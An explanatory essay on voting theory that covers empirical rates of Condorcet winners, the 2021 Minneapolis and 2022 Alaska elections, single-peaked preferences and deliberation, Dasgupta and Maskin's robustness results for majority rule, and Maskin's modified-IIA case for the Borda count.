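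Some correlations between voters make a majority winner less likely. If voters could hold only the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox, and each was equally likely, every contest would split about two to one and a large group would almost certainly have a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) proves that other distributions can make the chance of a winner much smaller than it is under impartial culture, which some researchers had thought gave the lowest possible chance. The impartial culture baseline is also not a realistic estimate for real groups.

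### What ranked ballots show

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted strict Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections or polls | Share with a winner | Average number of options | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections from 2004 to 2024 | 538 | 99.6% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 98.7% | 7 | 5,125 |
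| New South Wales and Victoria, 2015 to 2023 | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |
| Polls on a public website | 22,309 | 73.6% | 9 | 33 |

The averages for the online polls include only polls that had a majority winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) gives a similar figure for public elections, where 13 of 1,171 had no majority winner.

The online polls have more options and far fewer voters than the public elections, and both differences make a winner less likely. With so few voters, some of the polls without a strict winner probably have ties instead of cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, analysed an earlier set of 10,354 polls. He found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes but only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

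How often a majority winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes data from outside ordinary elections, such as Formula 1 results and rankings of cities. Overall, 86% of its profiles had a strict winner and another 8% had only a weak one. For city rankings, these shares were 37% and 28%, so about a third had no winner of either kind. We therefore can't infer much about groups that rank other things from a high rate of winners in political elections.

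### What surveys of voters show

Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so researchers often have to reconstruct voters' rankings from surveys. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and putting unrated options last.

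They found no cycle that left any of 212 parliamentary elections without a winner, and one such cycle among 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also drew 10,000 random resamples from each survey to see whether different respondents might have produced a cycle. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the resamples did.

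These results are much more reassuring than earlier estimates. In a 2014 literature review, Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%, and concluded that the importance of the paradox was still unsettled. That rate may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. Barbaro and Kurella avoid this problem by analysing nearly every election in one large dataset. But they treat each country as a single district, so they would miss a cycle within one constituency.

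They also mention a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. Most had no strict winner, but all had at least a weak winner, so this study also found no election in which every party lost to another.

Large groups can have cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll in which Danish voters compared possible prime ministers two at a time.

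The 2017 Dutch election shows why even close contests rarely produce a cycle. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results had reversed while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks, there would have been a cycle. But most people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD also prefer D66 to the VVD, so adding enough of them to put GroenLinks ahead of the VVD would also widen D66's lead over the VVD. The only strict ranking of the three parties that contributes to both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and only about 5% of respondents held it.

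Voters in these surveys usually disagreed along more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella's statistical analysis needed two dimensions to describe the ratings in 34% of elections and three in another 49%. Such elections can still have a majority winner without contradicting McKelvey's theorem about chains of majority votes, because an election offers only a few options and nobody can add a new one designed to beat the winner.

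### An election without a winner

Only two of the 538 American elections had no Condorcet winner. One was the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, where about 10,000 people voted. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of the three also beat both remaining candidates.

The city used ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. Worlobah won. If eight voters who preferred her to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

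The other case was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. One of the three contests in that cycle was decided by 46 votes in Todd and Volić's count. Both cycles therefore depended on at least one very close result.

### A winner who lost

A Condorcet winner can exist and still lose under the voting rule in use. This happened in August 2022, when Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, give the ballot counts:

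| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin had 58,973 and Begich had 53,810. Ranked-choice voting therefore eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin in the final round by 91,266 to 86,026. But head to head, Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 and Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. He lost because the first round counts only first choices, and he was mainly a second choice.

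The comparison between Begich and Peltola leaves out the 21,272 people who voted only for Palin. They could have reversed the result only if about 70% of them preferred Peltola to Begich. That is unlikely, because 90% of Palin's voters who named a second choice chose Begich.

Some Palin supporters would have got a result they preferred by staying at home. Peltola won, but if 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

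Peltola was the Condorcet winner in that year's regular election for the same seat, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023). Besides the special election, Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one American ranked-choice election that had failed to elect the Condorcet winner, the 2009 vote for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that ranked-choice voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner.

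Other systems put the Condorcet winner first less reliably. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner came first in 79% of presidential elections. It became the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections with proportional representation, although Condorcet winners that fell short often still joined the government. Vicente Fox won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election, but the surveys suggest he would have lost a two-way contest against each rival included in the analysis.

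### How close are real preferences to single-peaked?

PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of strict rankings, according to Elkind and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because one voter can be enough to break the condition.

Counting how many voters fit the best available axis is more informative. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) defines S as the largest share of voters whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same axis. If S is 0.8, we would have to remove at least 20% of the voters to make the profile single-peaked. We can also count how many options we would have to remove instead.

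The minimum value of S depends on the number of options. With three options and strict rankings, at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of voters. Putting that option in the middle of the axis makes at least two-thirds of the rankings fit. The minimum falls to one-third for four options and 2/15, or about 13%, for five.

In Alaska, the axis that fits the most voters puts Begich between Palin and Peltola. Of the 132,273 voters who named a second choice, only 8,297 ranked him last, so 94% fit this axis. In the Dutch survey, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties. With three options, the best axis always fits at least 67% of voters, so the Dutch result is only about 40% of the way from that minimum to a perfect fit, compared with 81% in Alaska.

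When preferences are nearly single-peaked, majority rule can still produce a cycle, but only if some of the contests are close. Suppose that everyone has a strict ranking of three options and a share e of voters rank the middle option, y, last. In any cycle, some option x beats y with a share a of the vote, and the third option, z, beats x with a share b. At least a + b − 1 of the voters belong to both majorities, and they rank z first, x second and y last, so a + b − 1 can't exceed e. The margins of victory are 2a − 1 and 2b − 1, which therefore add up to at most 2e. If 5% of voters rank the middle option last, the two margins total at most 10 percentage points, so at least one is 5 points or less.

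A group can also have a Condorcet winner when its preferences are far from single-peaked. In one of List and colleagues' cases, 232 people ranked five goals for an electricity company in Texas. Before they discussed the subject, only 24% had rankings that were single-peaked on the best-fitting axis, yet one goal was a Condorcet winner.

### Does discussion make preferences more single-peaked?

List and his co-authors wanted to know whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. People might learn to see an issue in the same terms even if they still disagree about what to do. For example, they might come to see energy policy as a choice between low cost and a clean environment, and place coal, natural gas and wind power in that order between the two.

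They tested this with data on 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question panels of experts and policymakers. At the end, they answer the original questions again. List and colleagues calculated S before and after the deliberation, choosing the best axis again each time.

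On average, S rose by 0.10. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas electricity policies and sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate: goals for Texas electricity companies | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High: New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state and the British monarchy | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

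The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the question of Australia's head of state, S fell from 0.83 to 0.78. The high-attention issues all had only three options, which raises the minimum possible S, but the pattern remains after adjusting for this.

Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average and increased on only four of the 13 issues, so the increase in S isn't just a result of participants coming to hold the same view.

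One objection is that participants may have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. List and his co-authors reply that learning seems to matter. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, S rose by 0.15 among participants who knew the most at the end and by 0.05 among the rest. But participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the better-informed ones may have differed in other ways.

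An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion itself was responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax sharing. In each half, S for tax sharing rose mostly or entirely while that group was discussing it. However, the experiment covered only 132 people, and S for the airport changed little.

The evidence from the 13 issues is also narrow. Nine concern electricity in Texas, and only three had already received much public attention. Some philosophers also object to the theory behind the study. They argue that agreeing on a single dimension is itself very demanding, and that requiring it leaves too little room for people who see an issue in fundamentally different terms.

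All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before discussion, so the study doesn't show that discussion resolved a cycle in any of these groups. Discussion did change the winner on eight of the issues.

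## In what sense is majority rule the most robust voting rule?

Majority rule fails when majority preferences form a cycle, but every other voting rule also fails on some preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) compare voting rules by the domains on which each meets five requirements. They prove that majority rule meets all five on every domain where some other rule does. They also prove that if a rule disagrees with majority rule on a domain where majority rule meets all five, there is some domain where majority rule meets them all and the other rule does not.

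### The five requirements

In this setting, a voting rule takes the voters' strict rankings and a list of available options, and chooses from the list. Dasgupta and Maskin want it to have these properties:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y and x is available, y does not win. (This is what Moulin's theorem calls efficiency.)
- Anonymity: if voters exchange rankings with one another, the winner stays the same.
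- Neutrality: if the options exchange names in every ranking, the winner's name changes in the same way.
- Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): a winner still wins after other options leave the list.
- Generic decisiveness: there is exactly one winner, apart from exact ties.

A rule "works well" on a domain if it has all five properties whenever every voter's ranking comes from that domain.

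Decisiveness needs an exception for ties because no neutral and anonymous rule can choose between x and y when exactly half the voters prefer each. Earlier work on majority rule, including a 1995 version of this theorem by Maskin, avoided even splits by assuming an odd number of voters. Dasgupta and Maskin dislike that assumption because it presumably holds only half the time. They instead assume infinitely many voters, one for each point between 0 and 1. A group's size is then its share of the electorate, and an even split is one of infinitely many possible shares. The same approach would work for a large finite electorate if decisiveness meant having a single winner in a high enough proportion of profiles.

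Formally, a rule is generically decisive if it has a finite list of exceptional ratios and chooses a single winner whenever no two-way contest divides the voters in one of them. For majority rule on single-peaked preferences, the only exceptional ratio is 1, an even split.

This definition doesn't quite fit other rules. Suppose 40% of voters rank the options x, y, z, another 40% rank them y, x, z, and 20% rank them z, x, y. Under plurality rule, x and y tie with 40% of first places each, although x beats y by 60% to 40%. Changing the size of the third group produces ties at infinitely many other ratios. So plurality rule isn't generically decisive on all rankings, although the 2008 paper states that it is. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, use a better definition that ignores ties that would have probability zero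 if group sizes varied continuously. The comparison with majority rule holds under either definition, because on the domains where plurality rule satisfies IIA, its only ties are even splits.

### Why no rule works well on all rankings

By Theorem 1 of the 2008 paper, no rule works well on the domain of all rankings when there are three or more options. Several rules fail only one of the required conditions. The Borda count fails only IIA, as in the first section's example of 100 voters. Majority rule fails only decisiveness, and so does a two-thirds rule, under which a winner must beat every losing option by at least two to one.

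The Condorcet paradox proves this theorem only if the groups can differ in size, because a rule may treat exactly equal thirds as an exceptional tie. *Is Majority Rule the Best Voting Method?* (Dasgupta and Maskin 2003), a version of the argument for general readers, gives an example in which 35% of voters rank the options x, y, z, 33% rank them y, z, x, and 32% rank them z, x, y. Suppose there are 100 voters and the Borda count gives one point for first place, two for second and three for third, so the lowest total wins. Then x wins with 198 points, against 199 for y and 203 for z. But if y withdraws, z beats x by 65 to 35, so the choice of x violates IIA.

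The general proof uses Arrow's theorem. If some rule worked well on all rankings, we could use it to build a group ranking, one pair at a time. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every voter's ranking, without changing their order, and see which wins. One of them must win, because everyone prefers both to all the other options. By IIA, the result depends only on how voters order x and y.

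The resulting group ranking would also be transitive. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, and move all three to the top. If y won, it would still have to win after z was removed, but it loses to x. Similarly, z cannot win because it loses to y. So x wins, and by IIA it also beats z. The procedure would therefore meet all of Arrow's conditions, which is impossible. This argument does not use neutrality, so dropping that condition would not remove the contradiction.

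### Where the Borda count and plurality rule work well

The Borda count and plurality rule can satisfy IIA on a restricted domain. Dasgupta and Maskin work out exactly when they do and compare those conditions with the no-cycle condition for majority rule.

| Rule | What must be true of every three options | Most rankings of the three that voters may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Everyone puts one of them in the same place: best, worst or middle | 2 of 6 |
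| Plurality rule | At least one is never best | 4 of 6 |
| Majority rule | At least one is never best, never worst or never in the middle | 4 of 6 |

The Borda count can fail even when voters hold only two different rankings. Suppose that, among 100 voters, 60 rank the options x, y, z and 40 rank them y, z, x. If a first place counts as 1 point, a second as 2 and a third as 3, and the lowest total wins, then y beats x by 160 points to 180. But if z withdraws, x beats y by 60 votes to 40. Majority rule cannot fail with only two rankings, because a cycle needs at least three.

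Plurality rule works well if only two of any three options are ever anyone's favourite. The winner then has more than half of the first places, and that share can only increase if another option withdraws. If all three can be favourites, supporters of two similar options can split their vote. The same condition determines when runoff voting works well, where the two leading candidates face each other in a second round unless one already has a majority.

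Neither rule works well on a single-peaked domain with three options, because each option can be somebody's favourite. An example in the 2020 paper, loosely based on that year's candidates in the 2016 Republican primaries, shows what goes wrong:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 25% | Kasich, Rubio, Trump |

These preferences are single-peaked on an axis with Kasich in the middle, and he is the Condorcet winner. Plurality rule elects Trump, but Kasich would win if Rubio withdrew. Runoff voting eliminates Kasich and then elects Rubio, but Kasich would beat Rubio by 65% to 35% if Trump withdrew.

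### Why majority rule works wherever another rule does

According to the first half of Theorem 2, if any rule works well on a domain, majority rule does too. Majority rule can fail only if the domain contains a cycle, so to prove this we have to show that no other rule works well on such a domain either.

Suppose a rule works well on a domain that contains the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Suppose also that the voters form 101 equal groups, and that everyone within a group has the same ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin choose the number of groups so that no contest can split them in one of the rule's exceptional ratios. Because the rule treats all voters and all options alike, the result of a two-way contest depends only on how many groups are on each side.

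Assume that 100 groups prevail against one. Let one group rank the options x, y, z, let another rank them y, z, x, and let the remaining 99 rank them z, x, y. If x won, IIA would require it to still win after y is removed, but 100 groups prefer z to x. If y won, it would have to still win after z is removed, but 100 groups prefer x to y. So z must win, and it must still win after x is removed. Only 99 groups prefer z to y, so 99 groups must also prevail against two.

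Now let one of those 99 groups switch to the ranking x, y, z. Then 99 groups prefer z to x and 100 prefer x to y, so z wins again. But only 98 groups now prefer z to y, so 98 groups must prevail against three. If we keep switching groups this way, fewer and fewer groups must prevail, until one group prevails against 100, which contradicts the assumption that 100 groups prevail against one.

The opposite assumption, that one group prevails against 100, also leads to a contradiction. The same profiles then make y the winner each time, so two groups prevail against 99, then three against 98, and eventually 100 against one. So no rule works well on a domain with a cycle.

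The second half of the theorem is that if a rule disagrees with majority rule on some profile (not counting exceptional ties) from a domain where majority rule works well, then there is a domain where majority rule works well and the other rule doesn't.

To see why, suppose a rule elects y over x although 60% of voters prefer x. Consider these voters:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
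|---|---|
| 40% | z, y, x |
| 20% | z, x, y |
| 40% | x, z, y |

Everyone prefers z to y, so y cannot win. If x won, it would also have to win with z removed, but the rule then elects y, even though 60% prefer x to y. If z won, it would also have to beat x with y removed. But 40% prefer x to z, and a neutral rule that elects the option preferred by 40% in one contest must do the same in the other, so x would beat z. The rule therefore has no acceptable winner. Majority rule elects z, and it works well on these three rankings because nobody ranks y best. The full proof adds other rankings so that the profiles compared under neutrality stay within the domain.

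### What "more domains" means

A rule is maximally robust if no other rule works well on all the same domains and at least one more. By Theorem 3, majority rule is essentially the only maximally robust rule. Any other maximally robust rule must agree with majority rule on every domain where either of them works well, apart from exceptional ties.

With three options, we can list all the domains, because the six rankings form only 63 non-empty sets. The Borda count works well on 15 of them, plurality rule on 36 and majority rule on 48. Majority rule's 48 domains include all 36 of plurality rule's, which include all 15 of the Borda count's. The theorem requires majority rule's domains to include every other rule's, so a single domain where another rule worked well and majority rule failed would disprove it, even if majority rule worked well on more domains overall.

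The order of the rules below majority rule depends on the exact requirements. In a draft from 2000, Dasgupta and Maskin required a full group ranking instead of a single winner and used a stronger form of neutrality that includes Arrow's version of independence. Under these requirements, the Borda count worked well on more domains than plurality rule. Majority rule came first under both sets of requirements, so its position is more convincing than the order of the other two.

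Inclusion doesn't measure how likely a rule is to succeed in a real election. A domain either allows a ranking or excludes it, whether one voter or a million would hold it. The Alaskan ballots in the last section included all six rankings of Begich, Palin and Peltola. No rule works well on a domain that includes all six, yet that election had a Condorcet winner. To justify majority rule in practice, we also need evidence that cycles are rare. The 2020 paper cites such evidence, including a study of presidential elections at the American Psychological Association that found almost no trace of the paradox.

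The theorem doesn't determine what to do when a cycle occurs, either. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner on every domain without cycles is as robust as majority rule, whatever it does elsewhere. In their 2003 essay, Dasgupta and Maskin suggest electing the candidate with the best Borda score among those who beat the most opponents. In the 35–33–32 example, each candidate beats one opponent, so the Borda score decides and x wins. Their 2020 paper uses a lottery, which would give each of the three an equal chance. Both methods are maximally robust, so choosing between them requires some other argument.

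### Dropping one requirement at a time

All five requirements are necessary for the result. Dasgupta and Maskin show this by dropping each in turn and finding a rule that then does at least as well as majority rule:

| Requirement dropped | A rule that then does at least as well | Where that rule meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Minority rule, which elects x if fewer voters prefer x to each rival than prefer the rival | The same domains as majority rule |
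| Anonymity | Dictatorship | All rankings |
| Neutrality | Unanimity rule with an order of precedence | More domains than majority rule |
| IIA | Borda count or plurality rule | All rankings |
| Generic decisiveness | Two-thirds rule | All rankings |

Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that IIA is the most controversial of the five, and their case against the Borda count depends entirely on it. Someone who thinks a losing option can provide relevant information has no reason to accept that case. Maskin later argued for the Borda count using a weaker form of independence.

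Dasgupta and Maskin also point out that some of the other requirements are less compelling outside elections. If a society is choosing between health care plans, fairness might sometimes override even a unanimous preference, which would violate Pareto. It might be right to give more weight to people with low incomes, which would violate anonymity. The 2000 draft replaces anonymity with a weaker condition, under which majority rule is still robust, but so are rules that give some voters more weight than others.

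Neutrality seems reasonable when the options are candidates, but less so when one of them is the existing constitution, because countries often make constitutional change difficult on purpose. According to *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Unanimity Rule* (Maskin and Dasgupta, 2003), unanimity rule becomes the most robust rule if IIA replaces the paper's stronger form of neutrality. Unanimity rule, described earlier, keeps two options in a default order, here called the order of precedence, unless every voter ranks them the other way.

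Unanimity rule can avoid cycles with five of the six rankings of three options allowed, compared with four for majority rule. With the order of precedence a, b, c, it can fail only if the rankings b, c, a and c, a, b are both allowed. If every voter holds one of these two rankings and each has some supporters, c beats a unanimously. But voters disagree about the other two pairs, so precedence puts a above b and b above c, which completes a cycle. Excluding either ranking prevents this and leaves five.

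The drawback of this robustness is that a single voter can block any change to the order of precedence, just as one voter can keep the budget low under Moulin's median when all the fixed ballots are at 0.

Neutrality excludes every median whose fixed ballots favour one end of the axis. If both fixed ballots in a committee of three are at 0, for example, 20 needs only one vote to beat 40, but 40 needs all three to beat 20. A neutral rule must set the same threshold for both. With an odd number of voters, this requires half the fixed ballots to be at each end, which gives the plain median and therefore the Condorcet winner. Neutrality thus rules out the bias towards low budgets or the status quo that Moulin's theorem allows.

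### Adding strategy-proofness

The 2008 theorem assumes that voters report their true rankings. The 2020 paper adds the requirement that no group of voters can gain by misreporting. Dasgupta and Maskin justify this requirement on the grounds that a rule given false rankings doesn't produce the outcomes its designers intended, and that voting becomes harder if people have to work out how everyone else will vote.

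An example from their 2003 essay illustrates both problems. Out of 100 voters, 59 rank the candidates Gore, Nader, Bush, Buchanan, and 41 rank them Bush, Nader, Buchanan, Gore. Gore has a majority of first places, but the Borda count, which here adds up each candidate's ranks and elects the one with the lowest total, elects Nader with 200 points, against 218 for Bush and 223 for Gore. Gore's supporters can change this by reporting the ranking Gore, Buchanan, Nader, Bush. Gore then wins with 223 points, against 241 for Buchanan. But if they only swap Nader and Bush, Bush wins with 159 points, which they like less than Nader winning. To pick a false ranking that helps them, they need to know how the other 41 people will vote.

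Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule satisfies strategy-proofness and the five earlier requirements on every domain without cycles. They also prove that no other rule satisfies all six on any domain.

The five original requirements don't guarantee this. Suppose voters can only rank the options x, y, z or z, y, x, and a rule elects the favourite of whichever group is smaller. When both groups have members, the Pareto requirement never excludes an option, because the groups disagree about every pair. The smaller group's favourite remains the winner if another option is removed. The rule therefore works well on this domain, even though it does the opposite of majority rule. But it isn't strategy-proof. If 60% of voters favour x and 40% favour z, the rule elects z, and half of x's supporters (30% of the electorate) could make x win by pretending to favour z.

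The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a rule elects y although a majority prefers x, say by 60% to 40%. By neutrality and anonymity, it must elect x when 60% prefer y. But then a third of y's supporters could pretend to prefer x, making the reported split 60% to 40% in favour of x, and the rule would elect y, as they want. A strategy-proof rule must therefore follow the majority whenever only two options are available. IIA extends this to longer lists. If a rule chose y from a longer list although a majority preferred x, it would also have to choose y over x when the other options were removed, which contradicts the two-option result.

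A third of one side's supporters would be a very large coalition, but Dasgupta and Maskin show that the result still holds if the rule only has to resist arbitrarily small ones. Even a small coalition can reverse a very close vote, so the rule must follow the majority in close contests. If the rule didn't follow a slightly larger majority, another small coalition could profit by making the contest look closer. Repeating this step extends the argument to majorities of every size.

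Majority rule faces a further problem if voters can submit rankings from outside the domain, because their reported rankings may form a cycle even when their true preferences have a Condorcet winner. Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule to handle this case by choosing at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside it. They prove that the extended rule is strategy-proof on every domain without cycles, but only by assuming that voters won't take risks. Under this assumption, a coalition misreports only if each member prefers every possible result of the lottery to the option that would win if they voted honestly.

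That is a strong assumption, as the following example shows:

| Share of voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 35% | y, x, z | y, z, x |
| 25% | z, x, y | z, x, y |

If everyone is honest, x wins. The false reports create a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, so each option has a one-third chance of winning. Voters in the middle group who badly want y and see little difference between x and z might prefer that gamble to a certain win for x.

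Majority rule also has a characterisation that doesn't require neutrality or IIA. In 2003, Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly argued that majority rule is the only non-dictatorial, strategy-proof rule on the domain of profiles with an odd number of voters and a strict Condorcet winner. They amended their paper in *Correction to “A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule”* (2016).

Strategy-proofness also limits what information a voting rule can use. Under range voting, each voter grades every candidate, say from 1 to 10, and the highest total wins. A voter who thinks x deserves 8 and y deserves 7 does better by grading them 10 and 1, because this gives x the greatest advantage over y. Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that if a rule is strategy-proof and decisive, then apart from exceptional ties its result can depend only on how voters rank the candidates, not on how strongly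 they prefer one to another.

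## Is the majority winner the right choice when people care unequally?

Majority rule gives a slight preference as much weight as a strong one. The Condorcet winner can therefore be much worse for the group as a whole than an option it beats. Suppose 100 people must choose between x and y, and we could measure what each option is worth to each person on a common scale:

| Number of people | Value of x to each | Value of y to each |
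|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |

Option x wins by 51 votes to 49, but its total value is 51, while y's is 94.9. Choosing y would leave each member of the majority worse off by 0.1 and each member of the minority better off by 1. *Flaws in Dasgupta and Maskin's Scientific American article*, a page promoting range voting, gives a more extreme example. One candidate would give 51% of voters a dollar each and kill the other 49%, while the rival would kill nobody and give the 49% $1,000 each. If everyone votes purely in their own interest, the first candidate wins.

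These totals are meaningful only if we can compare one person's values with another's. If the majority's values were ten times as large (10 for x and 9 for y), x would have the higher total, 510 to 508, yet everyone would vote as before. With two options, a ranking shows only which one a voter prefers, so no rule based on rankings can account for intensity.

### The median and the mean

Voters with single-peaked preferences can still care unequally, because one voter's liking may fall faster than another's as options get further from their peaks. Suppose five committee members have peaks at 0, 10, 20, 80 and 90. The median, 20, is the Condorcet winner, and the mean is 40. The table shows the committee's total loss under two assumptions.

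| Budget | If loss equals distance from the peak | If loss equals squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (median) | 160 | 9,000 |
| 40 (mean) | 180 | 7,000 |

If each member's loss equals the distance between the budget and the one they prefer, no budget has a lower total loss than the median, 20. Each unit the budget moves away from 20, in either direction, takes it further from at least three members and closer to at most two, so the total loss rises.

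With squared distance, members who are already far away lose more from each further unit, so the members at 80 and 90 have more influence on where the total loss is lowest. That point is the mean, 40, where the distances below (40 + 30 + 20) and above (40 + 50) both sum to 90. Choosing the median instead adds a loss equal to the number of voters times the squared gap between median and mean, here 5 × 20² = 2,000. Since a median and a mean are never more than one standard deviation apart, the total squared loss at the median is at most twice the minimum.

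The better assumption depends on the decision. If the members were choosing where to put a bus stop on a road, walking distance would be a natural measure of loss. If they were setting the temperature of a shared office, a small departure from someone's preferred temperature might hardly matter and a large one might be unbearable, so squared distance would be a closer fit.

Votes can't settle the question, because a member ranks all budgets by distance from their peak under either assumption, and so would cast the same vote in every contest. Likewise, when someone compares two responses from an AI system, the choice alone doesn't show how much better they think one is.

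The median is also guaranteed to minimize total loss only if everyone has equal stakes. Suppose each member's loss is proportional to the distance between the budget and their ideal, but the members at 80 and 90 lose twice as much per unit as the others. The total loss is then 290 for a budget of 20, 270 for 40, and 230 for 80, which is the minimum. This budget of 80 is the median we get by counting those two members twice.

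### Maskin's case for the Borda count

With three or more options, rankings contain some indirect evidence of intensity. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is too strict because it stops a rule from using this evidence. He compares two profiles, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third:

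| | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | Borda points per 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | x, z, y | y, x, z | x 245, y 210, z 145 |
| Second profile | x, y, z | y, x, z | y 255, x 245, z 100 |

No voter changes their order of x and y, but the Borda count reverses the group's order, which violates Arrow's condition. Maskin thinks the reversal is reasonable. In the first profile, the smaller group puts z between x and y, which suggests they see a large difference between the two.

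His argument assumes an observer who has no reason to expect any of the three options to be worth more than the others. If a voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is the whole distance from the voter's best option to their worst. Otherwise it is part of that distance. For example, if a voter's three values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between x and y would be 1/2 with z in between and 1/4 otherwise. The observer can't draw a similar conclusion about the gap from whether z ranks above both options or below both.

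Maskin therefore proposes modified IIA. Take any two profiles and any two options, x and y. The group must order x and y the same way in both profiles if every voter:

- orders x and y the same way in both, and
- ranks the same number of other options between x and y in both.

Without the second requirement, this would be Arrow's condition.

Arrow's IIA condition is attractive partly because it prevents vote splitting, and Maskin shows that the modified version does too. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality rule puts Trump ahead of Kasich, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win with 60% of first places. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so modified IIA requires the order of Kasich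 and Trump to stay the same. Plurality rule violates modified IIA because it reverses that order. Maskin uses a similar example against runoff voting and ranked-choice voting.

This definition of a spoiler is narrow because it covers only a candidate who moves from the bottom of ballots to the top. A losing candidate in the middle can still change the result. In the first section's example of 100 voters, y wins the Borda count but loses to x if z withdraws, because 49 voters rank z between x and y.

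A voter may also rank a candidate between two others for reasons unrelated to intensity. Suppose x's party nominates z, a slightly worse copy of x. Supporters of x then rank the candidates x, z, y, and supporters of y rank them y, x, z. This is Maskin's first profile, in which x wins, although y would beat x 55% to 45% without z. Maskin defends his assumption by imagining that society chooses the rule before knowing the options, but once people know the rule, they can choose which options to add.

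### Why modified IIA leads to Borda's points

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only procedure that produces a group ranking for every profile and satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and ranking consistency. Continuity means that if x ranks strictly above y, it still does after a small enough change in the share of voters holding each ranking. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups of voters would each produce the same ranking, without ties, the top option in that ranking must also come top when the groups vote together. According to Maskin, nearly every rule in use or in the literature meets all the conditions except modified IIA.

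The three rankings in the Condorcet paradox (x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y) help explain Borda's points. If a third of voters hold each ranking, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. Two-thirds of these voters rank x one place above y, and one-third rank y two places above x. Under modified IIA, the order of x and y depends only on those shares. Positive responsiveness then puts x above y if more than two-thirds prefer x, and y above x if fewer do. So if 60% rank x one place above y and 40% rank y two places above x, y must rank above x.

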